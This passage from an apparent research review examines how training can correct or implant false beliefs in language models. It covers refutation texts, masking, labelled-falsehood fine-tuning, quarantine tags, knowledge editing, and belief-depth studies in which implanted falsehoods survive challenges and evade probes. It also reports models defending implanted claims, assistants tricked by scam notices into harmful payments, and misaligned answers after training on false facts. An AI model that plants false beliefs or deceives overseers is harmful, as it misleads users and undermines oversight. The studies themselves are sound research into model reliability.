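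According to the KReC framework, refutation helps readers because they have the myth and the correction in mind at the same time. Training has only a partial equivalent. When the model predicts the myth's words, it has not yet reached the denial. By the time it predicts the denial, the myth is in its context, and training adjusts the internal activity at the myth's words so that it helps to predict the denial. This effect resembles the link between myth and correction that KReC predicts readers will form. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method built on it. But training only adjusts the model's predictions of the text. No step compares the myth with the answer the model would have given, so training has no equivalent of the surprise a reader may feel on finding that she was wrong.

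### How many refutations per endorsement

Suppose that the training text contains k refutations for every document that endorses a myth. Let w be the weight that a refutation's statement of the myth carries, compared with a real endorsement, when the model answers a plain question. If the model keeps the myth tied to "many people think", w is 0. If it ignores the phrase, w is 1. Copying frequencies then gives

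p(myth) = (1 + wk) / (1 + wk + k)

| Refutations per endorsement | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | 57% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 52% |

With w = 1, no number of refutations could bring the myth's probability below 50 percent, because each one states the myth as well as the truth. The column for w = 0 also describes ordinary explanatory texts, which never mention the myth. Under this formula, a refutation can at best match an ordinary text, whereas people learn more from refutations. A refutation could do better if w were negative, meaning that "This is wrong" made the myth less probable in other contexts too. It could also do better on a test in which someone states the myth and asks whether it is true, because refutations train the model for that situation and ordinary texts don't.

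Churina and colleagues varied the share of true and false texts in training. The same design could measure w if refutations replaced the true texts.

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that w can be close to 1. They began each false document with a notice that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic science, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. The model could easily recognize the documents as false when asked, but this ability hardly affected what it learned from them.

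But these documents differed from refutation texts, which state the myth briefly and spend most of their length on the truth. Each document was about 500 tokens long, and everything after the notice supported the false claim. The corrected bushfire posts that Tian and Rizoiu used led to hardly more false assertions than neutral text, but a corrected post does not have to repeat the false claim.

### The position of the denial and the format of the example

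If the denial comes first, the model can use it when predicting the myth. But Slocum and colleagues' notices came first and did little, even when they were more conspicuous. A denial in each sentence, such as "It is not true that winter comes when the Earth is farther from the sun", might work better than one at the top of a page.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false belief by training the model on conversations that began with an instruction saying that a set of claims was false and that the model must pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the trained model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the model learned to play a role and kept its usual answers separate. The same kind of instruction worked less completely at the top of documents. This result is useful for keeping a model from learning a falsehood, but it doesn't show how to correct one that a model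 already repeats.

A developer can also leave the myth's words out of the loss, which researchers call masking. The words stay in the model's context, so it still learns to predict the denial that follows them, but training no longer rewards it for producing the myth's words. In theory, this keeps w near 0 while keeping the denial in the training data.

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested masking on something close to a refutation of a model's own mistakes. They trained eight models on worked examples in which a model answers a trivia question, checks its answer with a second question, and then either confirms the answer or declines to give one. Some of the answers were false, and one version of the training included them in the loss while another masked them.

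Masking raised the share of correct answers in all eight models, by 1 to 8 percentage points, but it also raised the share of wrong answers in five of them. So training on the false answers mainly made the models decline more questions, including some they could have answered. It did not generally make them repeat more falsehoods, perhaps because the models had produced the false answers themselves and would already have given them a fairly high probability, which left little to learn. Masking might matter more for falsehoods that are new to a model.

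A refutation can be written as a document or as a question with an answer. The question format resembles how people will ask about the myth, so the model has less need to transfer what it learned to a different format. But the model may also learn other habits from the answers. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models on correct reference answers, and afterwards they affirmed false claims in only a few percent of cases. But the answers contained no reasoning, so the models learned to skip their own reasoning. Their accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 94 percent to 37 percent for one model and 76 percent for the other.

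### Training on false claims paired with corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose adding small "vaccine doses" of labelled falsehoods to fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false, and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers, so the false claims made up 5 percent of the examples. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are all small by current standards.

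On average, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40 to 52 percent. The share of false claims they rejected rose from 46 to 76 percent on a test of 200 claims not in the training data. All four models improved by similar amounts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by half a point.

Raza and colleagues also varied the dose for Mistral 7B.

| False claims in the training data | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
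|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

They recommend 5 to 10 percent, because a larger dose added little and lowered the MMLU score further.

The main weakness is that the rejection test, like the list of fifty psychology myths, contained only false claims, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. What matters is the difference

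share of false claims rejected − share of true claims rejected

This difference would be the same if the trained models also rejected 30 percentage points more true claims, in which case they would have learned only to be more sceptical. This is a real possibility, because every claim that came with a correction in training was false. The gain on TruthfulQA doesn't rule it out, since "no" is often the right answer there. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to refuse legitimate requests, but did not measure whether this happened. A demanding test would mix myths with truths that sound false, as *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* did.

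The comparison with untrained models also does not show which part of the training helped. The ordinary questions alone could have changed the scores, and the corrections might have worked without the false claims. Education researchers test the second possibility by comparing refutation texts with ordinary texts that give the same explanation.

In a further experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims. It then rejected 84 percent of new false claims about health, 62 percent of those about politics and 69 percent of those about science. If the untrained model rejected about 46 percent in every subject, roughly half of the gain on health carried over to politics and science. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned the typical style of misinformation, such as vague references to experts. General scepticism would also carry over to other subjects,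 but it would not alone explain why the model did best on health.

### Training with true and false examples

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) included genuine examples in both training and the test. They studied messages that could lead an AI assistant to do something harmful, such as paying a fraudster. The assistant read a message, received a request from the user, and could then submit a form, send a payment, share a message or schedule an event.

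Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 498 notices. Half were false, and the correct response was to do nothing and explain that the message showed signs of being false or a scam. The other half were genuine, and the correct response was to carry out the request. Only the response counted toward the loss, so the models were never trained to produce the false notices. A control version of each model received the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on 204 attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. None of the test items had appeared in training.

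In one condition, the models first rated how credible the message was. The last column of the table is the share of genuine requests carried out minus the share of harmful requests carried out.

| Model and condition | Training | Harmful requests carried out | Genuine requests carried out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | None | 78% | 98% | 20 |
| | Genuine only | 97% | 100% | 2 |
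| | False and genuine | 27% | 97% | 69 |
| Llama, no rating | None | 92% | 98% | 5 |
| | Genuine only | 98% | 100% | 2 |
| | False and genuine | 71% | 99% | 28 |
| Gemma, rating first | None | 87% | 98% | 11 |
| | Genuine only | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| | False and genuine | 16% | 84% | 68 |
| Gemma, no rating | None | 94% | 98% | 4 |
| | Genuine only | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| | False and genuine | 44% | 99% | 55 |

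When the models rated the message first, they refused most harmful requests and still carried out most genuine ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical of everything, although Gemma refused about one genuine request in six. The control, training on genuine notices alone, made both models more willing to carry out harmful requests, so the benefit looks larger against the control than against the untrained models. When Llama rated the message first, the share of harmful requests it carried out was 70 percentage points lower than in the control and 50 points lower than in the untrained model.

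The protection was weaker without the rating. For Llama, it also varied so much between the three runs that the 95 percent interval for the change from the control ran from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase.

A warning in the prompt can be less selective. In the same study, a short warning about misleading claims reduced the share of harmful requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out from 29 to 7 percent, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests carried out from 89 to 48 percent. With the warning, Gemini's credibility ratings better separated false notices from genuine ones, but its actions became more cautious overall.

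The training in *Beyond Belief* probably did not teach the models that particular claims are false. All 249 false notices had the same reply, which gave no correct information, and many concerned invented organizations about which the models had no information. In the published example, the false notice announces that a university is closing immediately and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice announces that registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could tell these apart by their urgency alone. Detecting urgency is useful against fraud, but it would not help with the misconception that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, which people usually state without urgency.

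The two studies show that a modest number of labelled falsehoods can make small models reject many false claims or requests that were not in their training data. *Beyond Belief* provides better evidence that this rejection can be selective. Neither study shows that the models learned what is true instead.

### Penalizing the false words

Masking removes the reward for predicting a myth's words. Unlikelihood training goes further and penalizes the model for giving them a high probability. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the method, and *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes its use to stop models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token x, the loss is

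−log(1 − p̂(x | text so far))

This loss is 1.20 when the model gives x a probability of 0.7 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so training lowers the probability.

Used on a myth, the method would teach the model to avoid certain words without teaching it that the claim is false. Penalizing "farther" after "winter comes when the Earth is" might only make "closer" more probable, which is no better as an explanation. It could also make the model worse at the true sentence "In July, the Earth is farther from the sun." If a refutation quoted the myth, the method would penalize an accurate report of what many people think.

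Wang and colleagues compared masking with unlikelihood training on OLMo 1B, a small open model. In one experiment, they trained it on facts about invented authors and tried to keep it from producing the authors' names.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 34% | 28% |
| Names masked | 4% | 21% |
| Names penalized | 2% | 22% |

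Masking alone nearly eliminated the names, even from answers to questions that contained them. Both methods made the model learn somewhat less about the authors. In a second experiment, on toxic Reddit posts, both methods taught the model to recognize toxic language without greatly increasing how much it produced. Unlikelihood training, but not masking, also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. These results favor masking, but a name or an insult is easier to mark than a false claim, which can take many forms.

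Newer methods that suppress unwanted answers can do serious damage to a model. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* tested two of them on its two reasoning models. Direct preference optimization reduced MMLU scores to between 2 and 15 percent at every setting, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Negative preference optimization had one setting that worked for one model, but the same setting left the other producing endless corrections.

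### Tagging or removing false documents

A developer can instead put a tag in front of unreliable documents during training and leave it out when people use the model. Ideally, the model would produce the falsehoods only after the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models learn more from statements whose tag has accompanied reliable information. But Slocum and colleagues put notices on false documents, which were in effect very explicit tags, and the model still learned plausible falsehoods.

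Tags may work better if the model isn't trained to produce them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a quarantine tag in a late stage of pretraining on a model with 120 billion weights. After later training on risky advice, the model behaved much more safely if the loss had excluded the tag, so that the model learned to respond to the tag but not to produce it. The researchers don't know why this helped. They measured unsafe behavior, and tags may work differently for false beliefs.

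Even a tag that worked perfectly would teach the model only where a claim appears, not that the claim is false. Wang and colleagues add that a model trained with tags still learns to produce the unwanted text, so someone might find a way to make it do so.

Filtering removes documents that repeat a myth, as developers already routinely do with toxic text. Filters can also remove individual claims. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers took incorrect claims out of documents and merged the rest into a training set. Filtering avoids training the model on the myth's wording and the risk of making it sceptical in general, but it doesn't teach the model to object when a user states the myth.

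Wang and colleagues found that training a model on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve its ability to recognize toxic ones, while training that included the toxic sentences did. False claims may be different, because a model that has learned what causes the seasons could in principle infer that Earth's changing distance from the sun does not cause them, even without having read a refutation.

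## Changing one fact or the ideas around it

If the Earth's distance from the sun caused the seasons, winter would come to the whole planet at once. Someone who learns that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons should also see why Australia has summer in January. Education researchers call it conceptual change when a correction reorganizes a set of connected ideas like this. A language model might instead learn one correct sentence about the tilt and still get related questions wrong.

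### Four conditions for conceptual change

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, compared a student who gives up a central idea with scientists who replace a theory. They proposed four conditions for such a change:

- Dissatisfaction: the student has met problems that the old idea can't solve.
- Intelligibility: the student understands the new idea well enough to explore it.
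- Plausibility: the new idea seems able to solve those problems and fits what else the student knows.
- Fruitfulness: the new idea leads to further insights.

They illustrated the conditions with interviews about Einstein's special theory of relativity, in which time passes differently for observers moving relative to one another. One student had read an explanation of this but still thought that time "only goes at one rate". She kept this belief in absolute time by comparing time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one chooses to put zero. A tutor accepted that moving rods shorten, but treated the shortening as a matter of perception. Both found a way to accept the theory's results while keeping the older idea.

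Students often remain satisfied with an idea after seeing an observation that contradicts it. They can reject the observation, call it irrelevant, keep it apart from their everyday beliefs, or reinterpret it. Posner and colleagues expected conceptual change to be gradual, with many false starts. They recommended experiments that create conflict and analogies that make the new idea clearer, but had not yet tested whether these would help.

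### Teaching methods and their effects

Later researchers tested such methods. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* combined 218 studies of 18,051 students and found an average effect of 1.10 standard deviations. The methods either created conflict with students' existing ideas, connected new ideas to familiar ones, or helped students put a concept in the right category, as when a student learns that heat is a process and not a substance.

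This effect is much larger than the 0.41 for refutation texts, but the two are hard to compare. A series of lessons can differ from ordinary teaching in many ways besides how it handles misconceptions, such as how much students take part.

One way to create conflict is to have students predict the result of a demonstration before they see it. In *Classroom Demonstrations*, Crouch and colleagues (2004) found that students who only watched understood the physics no better than students who never saw the demonstration, but those who first predicted the outcome understood significantly more. In *Effect of the Predict-Observe-Explain (POE) Strategy on Achievement in Science Education*, Koyunlu Ünlü combined 35 studies in which students predicted, observed and then explained a result, and found an average effect on achievement of 0.98.

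A bridging analogy starts from a case that students already understand. For example, many students doubt that a table pushes up on a book, so a teacher can begin with a hand pressing on a spring, move on to a book on a flexible board, and end with the table.

Students also learn more when teachers prompt them to explain the material to themselves. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) gives average effects of 0.79 for studying a text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples. These figures cover learning in general, so the effect on misconceptions could differ.

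### Equivalents for a language model

Each of these methods has a rough equivalent in training.

| Teaching method | Nearest equivalent for a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting, then observing | Training on examples where the model gives the truth a low probability | Analogy only |
| Showing what a new idea explains | Training on documents that spell out a claim's consequences | Tested, mostly with false claims |
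| Explanation by the learner | Training on worked explanations | Analogy only, though a related method exists |
| Bridging analogy | Ordering the training from familiar cases to difficult ones | Analogy only |

Next-token training already makes larger adjustments after larger prediction errors, but it has no equivalent of a student asking what else she got wrong. Rare names and typos also produce large prediction errors, so a developer would have to choose training examples for their content as well as the size of the error.

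The students wrote their own explanations, whereas a model trained on worked explanations learns to reproduce someone else's. Deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues published in 2024, comes closer to what the students did. A model writes statements that follow from a text, judges which are likely to be true, and then trains on those. The model works out consequences, but it doesn't explain why something is true.

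Training a model on ordered examples is a looser parallel to teaching a student with a bridging analogy. The analogy works only if the student recognizes that the spring and the table are alike, and putting examples in a helpful order doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize what they have in common. Order could also affect a model because recent training text tends to have more influence than earlier text.

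### Edited facts and the questions around them

Much of the early research on how far changing one fact affects a model's related answers used knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to replace one fact with another. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model's answers should also place the tower in Italy and give Italian as the language spoken around it.

Two tests from 2023 checked for such changes. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and colleagues, covers facts closely connected to the edited one. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, contains questions that require combining the edited fact with others. On both tests, the editing methods of the time could change the fact itself but often failed to change the answers that follow from it.

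Slocum and colleagues considered such tests too narrow and proposed a broader measure called belief depth, which covers whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: instructions in the prompt, an editing method called AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 documents.

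The claims varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, contradicted basic knowledge.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three parts of the measure. Training on documents did best, since the model often dropped claims given only in its instructions once they were challenged.

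In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept asserting the claim, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true.

Slocum and colleagues also tested longer reasoning, but letting a Qwen model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on the implanted claims. One answer included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still recommended 450°F. It dismissed the conflicting information, much as Posner's students explained away results that didn't fit their ideas.

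The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activations for ordinary true and false statements. After the model was trained on documents containing the implanted claim, the probe usually classified that claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the least plausible claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any internal difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, trained probes to tell true from false on all but one claim, and tested the probes on the one left out. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

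Even when a probe detects a falsehood, the model may not reject it. The invented documents, for example, contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that difference.

### Why varied documents work better than an edit

An edit such as replacing 350°F with 450°F changes what the model associates with one phrase. Much else the model has learned still fits the old temperature, including recipes, how quickly sugar burns and how long ovens last. The model may therefore give the old answer when a question involves one of these. Editing too few facts doesn't fully explain the failure, because Slocum and colleagues made a separate edit for every clause of the false story.

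Training on documents can change more of these associations. A recipe, a safety manual and a news report about a bakery each contain different words that depend on the 450°F claim, so the model can lower its loss on all of them only by connecting the claim with many subjects.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the least variety, the documents were all paraphrases of one description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks. A developer who checked only direct answers might conclude that paraphrases were enough.

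With the total amount of training held constant, the model learned plausible claims about as well from a smaller set of documents repeated many times. For one implausible claim, however, the model's answers agreed with the claim 80 percent of the time after training on 40,000 documents, but only 50 percent of the time after training on 2,000 repeated ones. Varied documents also worked better than plain explanatory text of the same total length, which is a reason to correct a misconception through many kinds of document, not only explanations of the error.

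Success also depended on the probability the model assigned to the false option, compared with the true one, before training. This predicted about 60 percent of the variation in success between claims on most measures. We would expect the same from Posner's plausibility condition, although in a model the cause may just be the amount of earlier training text that contradicted the claim.

### Whether neighboring beliefs move

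*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained two small Llama 3 models on documents supporting one of three false claims. For each claim, it measured the probability of truth that a probe assigned to the claim and to 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely.

| False claim | 3B model: claim | 3B model: related statements | 8B model: claim | 8B model: related statements |
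|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A new dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

In the smaller model, belief in related statements rose each time, but belief in unrelated ones also changed. In the larger model, belief in related statements rose only for the claim about mathematics. This isn't necessarily a failure to draw conclusions, because some of the related statements hardly followed from the claim. One was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which the discovery of a dwarf planet makes only slightly more likely.

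The study also reports that strong prior beliefs did not resist change. Among related statements, those with the lowest starting probabilities rose most. Slocum and colleagues found implausible claims harder to implant, but both findings can hold because the two studies measured different things. A claim that starts low has more room to rise and can still end up low. In the 8B model, the cake claim rose by 0.38 but ended below one half, while the dwarf planet claim rose by only 0.09 and ended at 0.94.

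Training on false claims also weakened the model's internal distinction between true and false statements unrelated to those claims. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for obviously true and obviously false statements shrank from 0.88 to about 0.73. The falsehoods may not be the only cause, since training on mathematics problems shrank the gap to 0.75. Training on ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged.

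*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that training models on documents about a single false claim also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on three general tests hardly changed.

Learning a false rule can also affect a model's answers to problems where the rule doesn't apply. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to make the errors that students make. Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate even on types of problem to which the misconception didn't apply. Adding correct examples to the training data restored much of that accuracy for most misconceptions. The model kept making the student's error where the misconception did apply, but the training data was still teaching it that error.

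### What this implies for removing a falsehood

Most of these experiments put a falsehood into a model, but they still show that later training can displace a well-established belief. Llama had presumably been trained on thousands of recipes that use 350°F.

Replacing a misconception with a truth should be easier in one respect, because a true claim usually agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. The implanted claims that failed under challenge were mainly those that contradicted basic knowledge. But a popular misconception may have appeared in many kinds of text throughout pretraining, so documents that correct it might need to be just as varied.

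Belief depth also measures whether a model has adopted a new claim, but a correction must also stop the old claim from influencing answers. As the game about capital cities showed, direct questions can't establish whether a correction has worked.

### Side effects of training against a model's beliefs

Training a model to assert something it treats as false can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. One mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

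The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, roughly those that show harmful or deceptive tendencies. After training on wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the most extreme. The model's general abilities hardly changed. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had found the training answers less believable.

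Disbelief may not be the cause, because absurd answers also look like jokes or sabotage, and the model may have learned to behave like someone who gives such answers. A second experiment reduces this problem by using ordinary news events. For each of 12 events, the researchers trained the model to assert a false outcome, then used a probe to measure how strongly it still favored the true one. The more strongly the model favored the true outcome, the more misaligned its answers were. The correlation was 0.96 after the researchers excluded one exception, a claim about Pluto.

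They also compared two ways of producing the false training answers. In one, they told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the outcome had happened and what had followed from it. They removed these instructions before training, so only the questions and answers remained. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events and usually made the model believe the claim more. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false dataset, so screening the data would not have revealed the problem.

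A correction could carry the same risk, because it also trains a model against what it has learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model cannot distinguish a true update from a false one if both contradict its earlier knowledge. But the model in their experiment already favored the true outcomes, so the experiment did not test corrections of its mistakes. The conflict may also be weaker for a popular misconception, since the model's training text usually includes the truth as well.

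If the result does extend to corrections, developers should teach the model how the truth fits with other facts instead of only training it to state that truth. Varied documents might do this well, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers.
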